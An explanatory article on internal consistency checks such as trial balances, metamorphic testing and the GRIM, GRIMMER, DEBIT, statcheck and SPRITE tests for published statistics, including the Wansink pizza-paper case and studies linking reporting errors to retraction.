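# Internal consistency checks as partial verifiers of expert claims

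## What is an internal consistency check?

An internal consistency check tests whether the parts of a claim, or one source's answers to related questions, can all be true together. The person running it does not need to know whether the claim is true. Accountants, statistical offices and software testers have used such checks for decades. Researchers also use them to screen published studies for errors and, more recently, to test the answers of AI systems.

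The trial balance in double-entry bookkeeping is a familiar example. A bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and as a credit of the same amount to another. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper lists each account's balance in a debit or credit column and adds up both columns. If all the entries are right, the totals agree. In the worked example in OpenStax's *Prepare a Trial Balance*, a firm called Printing Plus has $24,800 in cash, $3,500 of equipment and five other balances on the debit side, and $20,000 of stock, $9,500 of revenue and two smaller balances on the credit side. Each column adds up to $34,000.

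When total debits and credits differ, there is a mistake, and the size of the gap can help locate it. If credits exceed debits by $200, one possible explanation is a $100 debit balance entered in the credit column. A gap divisible by nine suggests swapped digits. For example, writing $5,300 instead of $3,500 adds $1,800, which is nine times $200.

Matching totals prove much less. Lumen Learning gives the example of an unrecorded $100 payment to a supplier. The cash account and the account for what the firm owes both stay $100 too high, so the totals still match. If the bookkeeper instead enters the payment twice on both sides, both totals are $100 too low and still match. CliffsNotes' *The Trial Balance* lists double posting and entries in the wrong account among the errors that the procedure misses. The totals also match when someone invents a sale and books it both as revenue and as money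 that a customer owes.

### Claims, verifiers and error rates

A claim is anything a source presents as true, such as a set of accounts, a table in a medical paper, a forecast, or an answer from a language model. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) as an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer, and add that people can know it only in the most trivial cases.

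A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects claims. An ideal one would accept every correct claim and reject every wrong one. A partial verifier, such as the trial balance, can show that some claims are wrong but cannot show that a claim is right.

A consistency check can be hard or soft. No correct claim can fail a hard check if the check's stated assumptions hold, while a soft check flags claims that are improbable but may be correct. Statisticians make the same distinction between rules they call hard edits and soft edits. Writing in Statistics Canada's journal *Survey Methodology* in 2013, Scholtus gave an example of each that a statistical office might apply to company returns. The hard edit is that profit equals turnover minus costs. This holds by definition, so any return that breaks it contains an error. The soft edit is that profit is at most 60% of turnover. A return that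 breaks this rule looks suspicious, but companies are occasionally that profitable. Scholtus observed that automatic editing software either ignored soft edits, and so missed errors, or treated them as hard, and so marked correct figures as wrong.

The clause about assumptions matters even for simple subtraction. A company might have a turnover of $10.4 million, costs of $7.6 million and a profit of $2.8 million. Rounded to whole millions, the figures become 10, 8 and 3, and 10 minus 8 is not 3. Each figure is correct to the nearest million. They fail the check only because it treats them as exact, and they would pass a version that allowed for rounding.

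Three rates describe how well a check performs on a body of claims:

- Coverage is the share of claims that report enough for anyone to run the check at all.
- Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that fail the check.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that fail it. For a hard check this is zero as long as the assumptions hold.

Coverage and sensitivity are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 papers contain an error, 40 of them print the numbers the check needs, and 10 of those 40 fail the check. The check has caught 25% of the wrong papers it could examine and 10% of all the wrong papers. Both figures are legitimate, but a sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows which group of papers it describes.

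Authors in the technical literature use "soundness" and "completeness" in opposite senses. Barr and colleagues call a test sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, call a check sound if every violation it reports is a real error, which is what Barr and colleagues call completeness.

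### The general form

Fluri and colleagues also gave these checks a general form. In words: if some questions stand in a relation P to one another, then their true answers must stand in a relation Q. In symbols, with x₁, …, xₙ for the questions and y₁, …, yₙ for their true answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

Let f be the source under test, which could be a person, a paper or a program, and let f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) be its answers. The checker looks for questions that satisfy P but whose answers violate Q. If every answer were right, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ, and the answers would satisfy Q because the true answers do. So if the answers violate Q, at least one is wrong, and the checker can conclude this without knowing any of the y's.

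For an arithmetic example, let the three questions be what a company's turnover, costs and profit were. P is the condition that all three concern the same company and year, and Q is the condition that the third answer equals the first minus the second. A source answers $50 million, $38 million and $15 million. Since 50 minus 38 is 12, at least one answer must be wrong. The check does not show which one, because any two of the answers could be correct together. Changing the turnover to $53 million, the costs to $35 million or the profit to $12 million would make the answers consistent.

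Forecasts can be checked the same way, even before anyone can know the outcome. Fluri and colleagues used the example of the 2026 football World Cup, which was three years away when they wrote. A team must advance from its group to win the tournament, so whatever the correct probabilities are, its chance of winning cannot exceed its chance of advancing. A forecaster who gives a team a 20% chance of winning and a 15% chance of advancing has made at least one bad forecast.

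The two examples differ in how much they rule out. Once a source has stated turnover and costs, only one profit figure passes. But if a forecaster gives a team a 20% chance of winning the tournament, any figure from 20% to 100% passes for its chance of getting through the group stage. The forecaster could give those chances as 20% and 60% for a hopeless team and still pass. How many errors a check can catch therefore depends heavily on how tightly Q constrains the combination of answers, and an equation generally constrains it more tightly than an inequality.

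This form of check works on a single document as well as on a series of questions, because each number in a published table is in effect an answer to a question about the same study. Some tests of published research rely on relations between such numbers. GRIM, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated number of people. Fluri and colleagues intended the check for AI systems and applied it to chess engines, language models' forecasts and legal decisions.

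### Where the idea comes from

Software testers used this method well before AI researchers did. To test a program, someone has to run it on an input and decide whether the output is right. Testers call the procedure for deciding this a test oracle, a term that Barr and colleagues trace to a 1978 paper by William Howden. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle is easy to create for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, because the right answers are common knowledge. Most programs are harder to check. People write programs to simulate an ocean or find the best route through a network because they do not already have the answer, and working it out by hand may be slow or infeasible. This lack of a reliable way to judge an output is called the oracle problem.

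One way around it is to predict how a program's outputs should relate to one another, which is usually easier than predicting the outputs themselves. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) puts this observation at the center of the approach. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, turned the idea into a procedure. A tester takes a test that the program has apparently passed, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the program again and compares the two results.

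Chen and colleagues' clearest example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It outputs a path from c to a that has length 34 and runs through d and b. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest path from a to c must also have length 34. And since b lies on the reported path, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Chen and colleagues had planted a mistake in the way the program updated its distances, and rerunning it on these pairs of points exposed the mistake.

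When a check shows that at least one answer is wrong, the first answer may still be right, as another of their examples shows. A program for solving simultaneous equations received three equations and gave the correct solution. Changing the order of the equations cannot change the solution, yet when the testers swapped two of them, the program reported that no solution existed. The disagreement revealed a real fault in the program, but a tester who concluded that the first answer was wrong would have been mistaken.

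The relations don't have to be numerical equations. Barr and colleagues describe work by Zhou and others on search engines, where nobody knows the full list of correct results. A search for pages matching either of two terms should return at least as many pages as a search for one of the terms alone. If it returns fewer, at least one of the two searches has returned the wrong results.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of correctness. For example, Barr and colleagues mention a relation that holds for the exponential function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to a given power. The function's value at any number, such as 0.3, times its value at the negative of that number equals 1. A program that breaks this rule is certainly faulty. But a program that raised 2 to the given power, instead of e, would always obey the rule and still give the wrong answer for every power except zero.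 Chen and colleagues described the same asymmetry in the computer scientist Manuel Blum's "program checkers", which are small programs that examine the output of larger ones. A checker's rejection proves there is an error, but its acceptance does not prove the output is correct.

Someone also has to find the relations. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from knowledge of each problem and of the mistakes programmers tend to make in it, and Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of relations the biggest challenge in the field. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, but they aim it at questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to work out.

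### Internal and external checks

An internal check uses the information a source supplies and the rules of arithmetic, logic or the subject matter that any true answer must obey. An external check brings in evidence from elsewhere, for example by repeating an experiment or comparing a paper's figures with a public register or another laboratory's results.

Bookkeepers use both. *ACCA FA Syllabus E. Preparing A Trial Balance*, a set of study notes from aCOWtancy, lists bank reconciliation among the controls that may catch what a trial balance misses. In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper compares the firm's cash account with the bank's statement. The unrecorded $100 payment left the two columns equal, but this comparison reveals it because it appears only on the bank statement. The bank statement is an anchor, meaning a fact that the checker holds independently of the claimant and can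 test the claim against.

Internal checks miss some errors that external checks can catch, but they are worth doing, mostly because they need fewer resources and less access. A second experiment takes money, time and people with the right skills, while a subtraction takes seconds and needs only the published page. Chen and colleagues note that Blum's definition requires a checker to run faster than the program it checks, because otherwise it would be of little practical use. A check that fast can cover every output, including the great majority that nobody would pay to investigate.

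An internal consistency check also helps people who could not carry out the investigation themselves, whatever their resources. In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/expert problem. A scientist can judge how far to trust another scientist by comparing that person's views with their own, but a novice has no views on the subject, or none firm enough for the comparison. Much of the evidence left to novices is about the expert rather than the claim, such as credentials, financial interests, past record and the opinions of other experts. An internal consistency check is one of the few tests that a novice can apply to the claim itself.

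The same logic applies when experts disagree. Goldman notes that a listener may have some reason to believe each of two experts, but cannot be justified in believing both when their statements plainly conflict. From the conflict alone, the listener can tell that at least one expert is wrong, but not which one.

The novice still needs some knowledge to tell whether the questions stand in relation P, which is not always obvious from outside a field. For example, a company might report that every employee got a raise last year and that its average wage fell. These statements look contradictory, but both can be true if the company hired enough people on low pay.

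## How do the checks on published numbers work?

Most checks on published research use three kinds of figures. The mean, or average, is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05.

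These numbers all come from the same data, so they constrain one another. A reader who has only the paper can often use some arithmetic to tell when no data set could have produced them.

### GRIM: is the mean possible?

The simplest check is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced it with an invented study in which 28 people drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The paper gives their mean rating as 5.19.

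Every rating is a whole number, so the 28 ratings must add up to a whole number, and the mean must be a multiple of 1/28. A total of 145 gives 5.179, which rounds to 5.18. A total of 146 gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains a mistake. The procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number: 145.
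3. Divide by the number of people and round as the paper does: 145 / 28 = 5.18.
4. Compare the result with the reported mean. Here 5.18 is not 5.19, so the mean fails.

Checking the nearest whole number is enough. Rounding a mean to two decimals changes it by at most 0.005, which changes the total for 28 people by at most 0.14. The true total would therefore have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46, a range that contains no whole number.

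The check works for anything people record in whole numbers, such as ages in years, the number of puzzles solved, or ratings on a scale of any range. A value that falls exactly halfway, such as 13/8 = 1.625, could be rounded to 1.62 or 1.63 depending on the rounding rule, and Brown and Heathers accepted both.

Psychologists often average several questions into one score, which makes more means possible. With three questions, each person's score is a multiple of one third, so the tester replaces the number of people, N, with N × L, where L is the number of questions. In another of Brown and Heathers' invented examples, 21 people answer three questions about how rich, famous and successful they feel, and the mean score is 3.77. N × L is 63, and 3.77 × 63 = 237.51. The nearest whole number is 238, and 238/63 rounds to 3.78, so the mean is impossible. If the paper had added up the three answers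 instead of averaging them, each score would be a whole number and the tester would use 21 instead of 63.

GRIM loses power as the sample grows. A two-decimal mean can end in any of 100 pairs of digits, from .00 to .99, and with 28 people only 28 of those endings can occur. The other 72 are impossible. The documentation for scrutiny, a free package of these checks, gives the general formula in scrutiny's *GRIM*. If the paper reports D decimals, the share of impossible values is

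P = max(0, (10ᴰ − N × L) / 10ᴰ)

With one question and 75 people, P, the chance that a random mean fails the check, is 25%. With 100 or more people, it is zero. The check has more chances to find an inconsistency when a paper reports several means. Brown and Heathers calculated that if six means from groups of 75 were random numbers, all six would pass only 17.8% of the time.

P is the chance of catching a wrong figure that is effectively random, but many wrong figures are not random. For example, if an author copies a mean from the wrong row of a table, and both rows describe the same 28 people, the copied figure always passes because it is a possible mean for 28 people.

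The number of decimals matters as much as the sample size. A mean with one decimal is testable only for groups of up to nine people. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a fraction with three decimals, so it is testable for groups of up to 999. As an exercise, Brown and Heathers asked whether 29.1% of 847 people could have agreed with a statement. This is impossible, because the figure is 29.0% if 246 people agreed and 29.2% if 247 did.

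### GRIMMER: is the standard deviation possible?

*The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended the idea to standard deviations. Anaya used a computer to list the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for whole-number data and found that they follow repeating patterns. Allard later showed in a blog post that ordinary algebra gives a simpler test.

Suppose five people answer a question in whole numbers, and a paper reports a mean of 3.00 and an SD of 1.10. The mean passes GRIM, since the answers can add up to 15. The usual formula for the SD is

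s = √( Σ(x − mean)² / (N − 1) )

where Σ means "add up over all the people". Squaring the SD and multiplying by N − 1, which is 4 here, recovers the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. Each answer is a whole number and the mean is exactly 3, so each deviation is whole, and so is the sum of their squares.

An SD printed as 1.10 was between 1.095 and 1.105 before rounding. The sum of squared deviations must therefore be between 4 × 1.095² = 4.80 and 4 × 1.105² = 4.88. That range contains no whole number, so the SD is impossible.

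An SD of 1.12 fails for a different reason. The sum of squared deviations would have to be 5, the only whole number between 4 × 1.115² = 4.97 and 4 × 1.125² = 5.06, but it must also be even. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, which is even. Squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even, so the squared deviations must also have an even sum. The closest possible sums are 4 and 6, which give SDs of 1.00 and 1.22.

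Most means are not whole numbers, so Allard's general version uses the squares of the answers themselves:

Σx² = (N − 1)s² + N × mean²

If every answer is a whole number, the sum of the squared answers must be a whole number too, and it and the sum of the answers must be both odd or both even. Allard applied this test to a published study in which 18 diners rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten. The paper reported a mean of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. The mean implies that the ratings add up to 62. Allowing for rounding, the squared ratings must add up to between 316.85 and 317.69. The only whole number in that range is 317, which is odd, while 62 is even. So no 18 whole numbers have both that mean and that SD, although the mean alone passes GRIM.

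These results assume that the authors divided by N − 1 when calculating the SD. Some authors divide by N instead. An SD of 1.10 for the five people would then be possible, because 5 × 1.10² is 6.05 and the range that rounding allows around it includes 6.

When Allard tested about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50 people, GRIMMER rejected about half of those that had passed GRIM. How often it rejects a combination depends on both the SD and the sample size. The sum of squares can change only in steps of 2, so neighboring possible SDs are roughly 1/(s × (N − 1)) apart, where s is the SD and N is the sample size. Once that gap is smaller than 0.01, any SD reported to two decimals will pass. In Anaya's simulations, GRIMMER rejected nothing in samples of 51 or more people if the SD was above 2. With SDs below 1, it still rejected 56% of combinations at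 99 people, where GRIM alone rejects only 1% of means.

### DEBIT: the special case of yes-or-no data

Researchers often code a yes-or-no answer as 1 or 0. The mean is then the share of people who said yes, and it fixes the SD almost completely. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the sum of the squares equals the sum of the answers, and Allard's formula reduces to

s = √( N/(N − 1) × mean × (1 − mean) )

The check based on this relation is called DEBIT, short for "descriptive binary test". In an example from scrutiny's *DEBIT*, a paper reports a mean of 0.35 and an SD of 0.18 for 20 people. The formula gives √(20/19 × 0.35 × 0.65) = 0.49, so an SD of 0.18 is impossible.

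DEBIT still works in large samples. The same documentation includes a group of 1,683 people with a mean of 0.19 and an SD of 0.35, which fails the check because the SD should be about 0.39. However, many papers report only a percentage for yes-or-no data, and DEBIT can't be used without an SD.

### Recomputing the p-value

A paper that compares two groups often reports a result like "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". The t statistic is the difference between the two means divided by a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. The number in brackets is called the degrees of freedom. For a simple comparison of two separate groups, it is the total number of people minus two, so there were 30 people here.

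The t statistic and the degrees of freedom together determine the p-value. If there is no real effect, a t of 1.90 or more occurs about 3.4% of the time with 28 degrees of freedom, and a t of −1.90 or less occurs equally often. The two-sided p-value, which counts both directions, is therefore about .07. The printed .03 is wrong, and the error matters because it puts the p-value below the .05 threshold. It would be right only for a one-sided test, which counts one direction and so halves the p-value. The program statcheck, by Michèle Nuijten and colleagues, finds such results in the text of papers and recomputes them automatically.

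A reader can also go one step further back and recompute the t statistic itself. Brown and Heathers describe two groups of 44 people, with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and SDs of 1.18 and 1.22. For groups of equal size,

t = (5.36 − 4.77) / √((1.18² + 1.22²) / 44) = 2.31

which gives a p-value of .02. Now suppose the author accidentally types 5.63 instead of 5.36. The new mean fails GRIM, because 248/44 rounds to 5.64. It also implies a t of 3.36, while the paper still prints 2.31. This mismatch suggests that the author analyzed the data correctly and made the mistake when typing up the result.

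### SPRITE: what could the data have looked like?

Some figures pass all of these tests and still cannot be right. Anaya gives the example of a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 100.8 for five positive whole numbers. These figures pass GRIMMER because the test allows negative numbers. But five numbers with that mean add up to 10, so even if zeros were allowed, the largest possible variance would be 16 (from 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, dividing by N as Anaya does).

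SPRITE, short for "sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques", helps find problems in reported figures by building data sets that match them. It needs the sample size, the mean, the SD and the range of possible values. The program starts with any data that have the reported mean, then adjusts the values, keeping the mean fixed, until the SD matches too.

For example, five answers on a scale from 1 to 5 might have a mean of 3.00 and an SD of 1.22. The program might start with 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which has an SD of zero. Raising one answer by a point and lowering another by a point gives 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, with an SD of 0.71. Doing the same to two of the remaining 3s gives 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, with an SD of 1.00. Raising one of the 4s and lowering the other gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, with an SD of 1.22. A different series of changes could lead to 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, the only other set of answers that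 fits.

With larger samples, far more data sets fit the published numbers, and the reader looks for features they share. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) describes a study of how many carrots children aged three to five ate. SPRITE's reconstructions suggested that some of the children must have eaten 46 or more. This is arithmetically possible, so SPRITE works here as a soft check, and the reader has to know roughly how many carrots a small child can eat to see the problem.

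Crone and Green also warn that SPRITE searches by trial and error. Each reconstruction is only one of many candidates and may look nothing like the real data. For the same reason, a failed search does not prove that no matching data set exists.

### What a paper has to report

| Check | What the paper must report | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Mean and group size, for whole-number data | Finely measured quantities; two-decimal means when people × questions reaches 100 |
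| GRIMMER | The same, plus the SD | Finely measured quantities; large groups with widely spread answers |
| DEBIT | Mean, SD and group size, for yes-or-no data | Papers that give only a percentage |
| p-value recomputation | Test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value | Papers that leave out the test statistic or use no significance test |
| SPRITE | Mean, SD, group size and range of possible values | Finely measured quantities; papers that give no SD |

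Psychology experiments with small groups and rating scales suit these checks unusually well. GRIM and GRIMMER cannot check blood pressure results from a drug trial with 400 patients per group. They also cannot check reaction times recorded in fractions of a millisecond, or averages that a statistical model has adjusted for age or income. None of the five checks works on results presented only in graphs, unless someone can read exact values off the page.

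Even in a small study, the test can be inconclusive if the group sizes are missing. The scrutiny documentation describes a study of 40 people that reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups without giving the group sizes. A mean of 4.71 is impossible if each group had 20 people. But Patricia Bauer and Gregory Francis, who examined the study for the journal *Psychological Science*, found that both means are possible if the groups had 23 and 17 people. The documentation adds two more splits that work, 19/21 and 16/24.

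Even when a paper contains everything GRIM needs, a tester has to read the methods, work out each group's size and match it to the right mean. *In which science actually self-corrects, for once* (Brown, 2017) explains that a paper may never state that a group had 56 members, only that the researchers recruited 59 people and excluded three who had not finished. Brown therefore welcomed a 1998 article by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck on praising children, which had 50 testable means in its tables. Seventeen of them failed, and Mueller and Dweck traced several of the failures to unclear reporting.

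Recomputing p-values, as statcheck does, is easier to automate than GRIM because the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value usually appear together. In 2017, Brown wrote that GRIM, unlike statcheck, could not be automated with the AI of the time. Pleunes has since applied AI-powered data extraction to both checks in a Leiden University thesis.

### What Brown and Heathers found

To see how often published means fail the check, Brown and Heathers collected 260 psychology articles from 2011 to 2015 that contained the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale. They took 100 each from *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and 60 from the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*.

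They had to set aside 189 of the articles, mostly because the data were unsuitable or the samples too large. That left 71, so coverage was 27%, even though they had picked the articles for their rating scales. In 35 of the 71, every mean they could test was possible. The other 36 had at least one impossible mean:

- 15 articles had one or two inconsistencies that looked like typing errors and hardly affected the conclusions.
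- 5 had a few that might affect the main results, or had results that made no sense as described.
- 16 had a larger number, and in some of these more than half of the testable values failed.

About half of the testable articles failed, or 14% of all 260 articles. Neither figure measures the share of articles with a wrong mean, because some wrong means pass by chance and Brown and Heathers counted an article as consistent even if they could test only a few of its figures.

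They then requested the data for the 21 articles in the two more serious groups. They received data for eight, and enough information to check the means for another. Of the remaining 12 requests, five were refused, two of them in identical words. Four were met with promises of data that never came, two got no reply, and one could not be delivered because no author could be reached.

All nine articles that Brown and Heathers could examine had at least one genuine reporting error. The most common was a wrong sample size, often because the authors had excluded some participants from the analysis but still counted them in the text. One author had rounded an SD twice, from 1.2849 to 1.285 and then to 1.29. Brown and Heathers had also wrongly identified some of the means in one article as impossible, because those means came from a scale with several questions, which the authors had reported correctly.

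Three of the nine articles had much worse errors and needed extensive corrections, according to the published version of *The GRIM Test*. In one, a spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, so one group's mean and SD were included in another group's calculation as if they were two more participants. The data behind another revealed further mistakes in the analysis, most of which an earlier published correction had not addressed. In the third, the author found a serious error while preparing the data to send.

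The nine-out-of-nine result comes only from the articles that looked worst and whose authors cooperated, so it does not show that all 36 failures were real errors.

Brown later received one of the 12 missing data sets through a colleague. *From the GRIM archive* (Brown, 2025) describes the article, a 2011 study of whether a bitter drink makes people's moral judgments harsher. Seven of its 12 means had failed GRIM because of a harmless mistake. The article had swapped the sizes of two groups, printing 18 for the sweet-drink group and 21 for the water group. A mean of 1.76 is impossible for 18 people but possible for 21, since 37/21 rounds to 1.76. With the sizes corrected, every mean passed, and Brown could reproduce almost all of the results.

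The data set also contained ratings of how appalling people found each act, which the article never mentioned. The drink had a statistically significant effect on the published ratings (p = .002) but not on the unpublished ones (p = .091). None of the checks could have revealed this, because the authors had not printed any numbers from the unpublished ratings.

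## What do a failed check and a passed check each show?

### What a failure shows

*Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* describes a made-up paper that reports that 7% of Covid-19 patients died in hospital but gives the count as 5 out of 100. A reader can be sure there is a mistake, but any of the three numbers could be wrong, as with the company's turnover, costs and profit.

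Every check also relies on assumptions, and one of these may be wrong instead of a printed number. GRIM assumes that everyone in the group answered the question, and statcheck normally assumes that a test was two-sided. So a failure shows only that the printed numbers and the checker's assumptions cannot all be true. There are many innocent explanations:

- Missing answers. A mean of 5.19 was impossible for the 28 people who drank Kool-Aid in Brown and Heathers' invented study. If one of them had skipped the question, it would be possible, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19. Brown and Heathers found that missing answers explained some of the failures in at least two of the nine real articles they could examine.
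- An unstated one-sided test. The result "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03" is correct if the authors ran a one-sided test and forgot to mention it.
- Typing errors. The authors of one of the nine articles had printed SDs of 0.79 and 0.89 as 0.76 and 0.86.
- Careless rounding or notation. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, give the examples of .059 cut to .05 and of "p < .01" printed for a p-value of .012.
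- A mistake by the checker. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, ran statcheck on 394 papers and then reviewed every result it flagged. They confirmed 337 inconsistencies and threw out 40 false alarms. Such false alarms can arise when authors have corrected their p-values for running many tests, or have used a comma as a decimal point.

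An author might cut .059 to .05 by accident or because a significant result is easier to publish, and the printed number would be the same either way. In 47 of the 49 mismatches that Wicherts and colleagues found, the printed p-value was smaller than the recalculated one, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Random typing errors should go in both directions, so this imbalance looks suspicious, though part of it comes from how authors write p-values. When they write them as upper limits, such as "p < .05", only mistakes that make the result look stronger show up as errors. For example, "p < .01" is false for a p-value of .012, but "p < .05" is true for a p-value of .001 even though it understates the evidence.

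Researchers know little about how common each cause is. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* tested whether time pressure and public interest might cause inconsistencies. Papers on COVID-19 were no more inconsistent than other papers, which is indirect evidence against that explanation.

A failed check also doesn't show whether the paper's conclusion is wrong. Of the 337 inconsistencies that Claesen and colleagues confirmed, only 44 changed whether the result was statistically significant. Even those 44 don't necessarily overturn a conclusion, because a paper may have other evidence for its main claim, and p-values of .049 and .051 are almost equally strong evidence.

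### The pizza papers

Sometimes many small inconsistencies do point to something worse. The best-known case involved papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, headed by Brian Wansink, who was famous for research on why people overeat. Wansink wrote a blog post about a graduate student who had salvaged several papers from a study that had originally found nothing. The post drew criticism, and three researchers looked up the papers.

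van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017), in *Statistical heartburn*, examined four of them. All four appeared to describe the same 139 people at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet, where some diners paid $4 and others $8. The three researchers asked for the data and did not get it, so they worked from the published numbers alone. They found about 150 inconsistencies.

Many of the checks needed no software. One table gave means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten people, but the mean of ten whole numbers always has a zero in the second decimal place. In the same article, the group sizes added up to 89 in one table and 95 in another, while the degrees of freedom in the text implied totals of 87 and 86.

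Other problems appeared only when the researchers compared the articles. One article stated that pizza was by far the most popular choice on the buffet. According to another, women eating with men averaged 4.83 bowls of salad and 1.33 slices of pizza. Two of the articles also implied different numbers of people who ate exactly one or two slices:

| Article | One slice, $4 | One slice, $8 | Two slices, $4 | Two slices, $8 |
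|---|---|---|---|---|
| On how price affects ratings of the pizza | 15 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| On how price affects regret | 18 | 19 | 18 | 21 |

The article on regret seemed to cover a subset of the diners in the other article, so none of its groups should have been larger, yet three of the four were. The other article had left out 11 people with incomplete questionnaires. Even if all 11 had eaten exactly two slices, that would not explain the 21 extra people in the last two columns.

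There were so many conflicts that the researchers often could not tell which numbers were wrong. Their best guess was that the authors had made honest mistakes while dividing a single project into several papers. The lab later released its data, but van der Zee and colleagues found that the data left many of the inconsistencies unexplained and added new ones.

In April 2017, Cornell announced that an internal review had found that the alleged errors were not scientific misconduct. The statistician Gelman (2017) reproduced the statement on his blog. But the scrutiny spread to Wansink's other work, and in September 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* retracted six of his studies. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Cornell had told the editors that Wansink had not kept the original data and that it could not vouch for the results. A faculty committee found that he had misreported data, used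 problematic statistical techniques and failed to preserve his results properly. Cornell removed him from teaching and research.

That November, the radio station WRVO (2018) reported that the findings Cornell had released also included data falsification. Wansink denied fraud. In a statement published in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018), he admitted giving the wrong ages for preschool children in two papers. The Associated Press (2018) reported that he also believed other researchers would support all his findings.

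The 150 inconsistencies gave people good reason to ask for the data and examine the rest of Wansink's work, which brought the more serious problems to light, but they did not themselves prove misconduct. The case cannot show how often inconsistent papers hide such problems, because the blog post had already made these papers look suspicious. In the study of bitter drinks and moral judgment, by contrast, a harmless swap of two group sizes caused every GRIM failure.

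### Do visible errors predict hidden ones?

A paper with visible errors seems more likely to have hidden ones too, since an author who is careless with the numbers in a table may also be careless with the data behind it. This is hard to test because outsiders usually can't see that data.

Wicherts and colleagues used an indirect measure, whether authors would share their data at all. In 2005, Wicherts and others had requested the data behind 141 psychology papers, and most authors had not provided it. The 2011 study looked at 49 of these papers, from two journals, and recalculated the p-values of 1,148 results reported as significant. Authors had shared at least some data for 21 of the 49 papers and none for the other 28.

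The papers without shared data contained about half the results but 36 of the 49 mismatches. Seven papers had at least one result that was no longer significant after recalculation, and none of their authors had shared data. Some authors may have feared that a reanalysis would expose their mistakes. Wicherts and colleagues also suggested that careful researchers may make fewer errors and keep their data in better order, which makes it easier to share.

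Later studies did not support the finding. Claesen and colleagues first repeated the original calculations and got the same results. They then applied the same analysis to 286 papers from 2012, whose authors had also received requests for data. A result lost significance on recalculation in 14 of the 178 papers without shared data (8%) and in 7 of the 108 with shared data (6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They analyzed the mismatches in 96 reasonable ways, and only seven showed a significant association with data sharing. The data were still compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, from about 47% fewer mismatches in papers with shared data to about 31% more.

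Claesen and colleagues also traced the original association to a few papers. The association disappeared when they replaced the manual checks of the original papers with statcheck's results. They cite three other large studies, by Nuijten and others, that found no convincing link between data availability and the number of errors.

Even a solid link would have been limited evidence, because refusing to share data is not an error. Authors may have lost the data, moved to another job or promised participants confidentiality. Retraction is a more direct sign of serious trouble, and here the evidence is stronger. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) paired each of 50 retracted reports with an unretracted one from the same journal. The researchers removed every sign of retraction and gave all 100 reports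 to three scientists, who looked for statements that contradicted each other. The scientists typically spent about 23 minutes on a report and did not use specialist knowledge.

At least one contradiction was found in 42 of the retracted reports (84%) and 24 of the unretracted ones (48%). The retracted reports had 348 contradictions in total, and the unretracted ones had 131. A rule that flagged any report with three or more contradictions would have caught 70% of the retracted reports, but also flagged 34% of the unretracted ones.

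The contradictions probably did not cause many of the retractions. If they had, they would not have predicted anything. Journals had published critical letters or editorials about six of the retracted reports, and only one of these mentioned a contradiction. However, some of the retractions were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, which are weak evidence about whether the results were true. Four reports that journals had retracted for misconduct contained no contradictions.

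Nowbar, Mielewczik and colleagues (2014), in *Discrepancies in autologous bone marrow stem cell trials*, examined whether contradictions in 49 trials of a stem cell treatment for heart disease were related to the trials' results. The trials measured ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In the five trials without contradictions, ejection fraction changed by an average of only −0.4 percentage points with treatment. In the five trials with more than 30 contradictions each, it improved by an average of 7.7 points.

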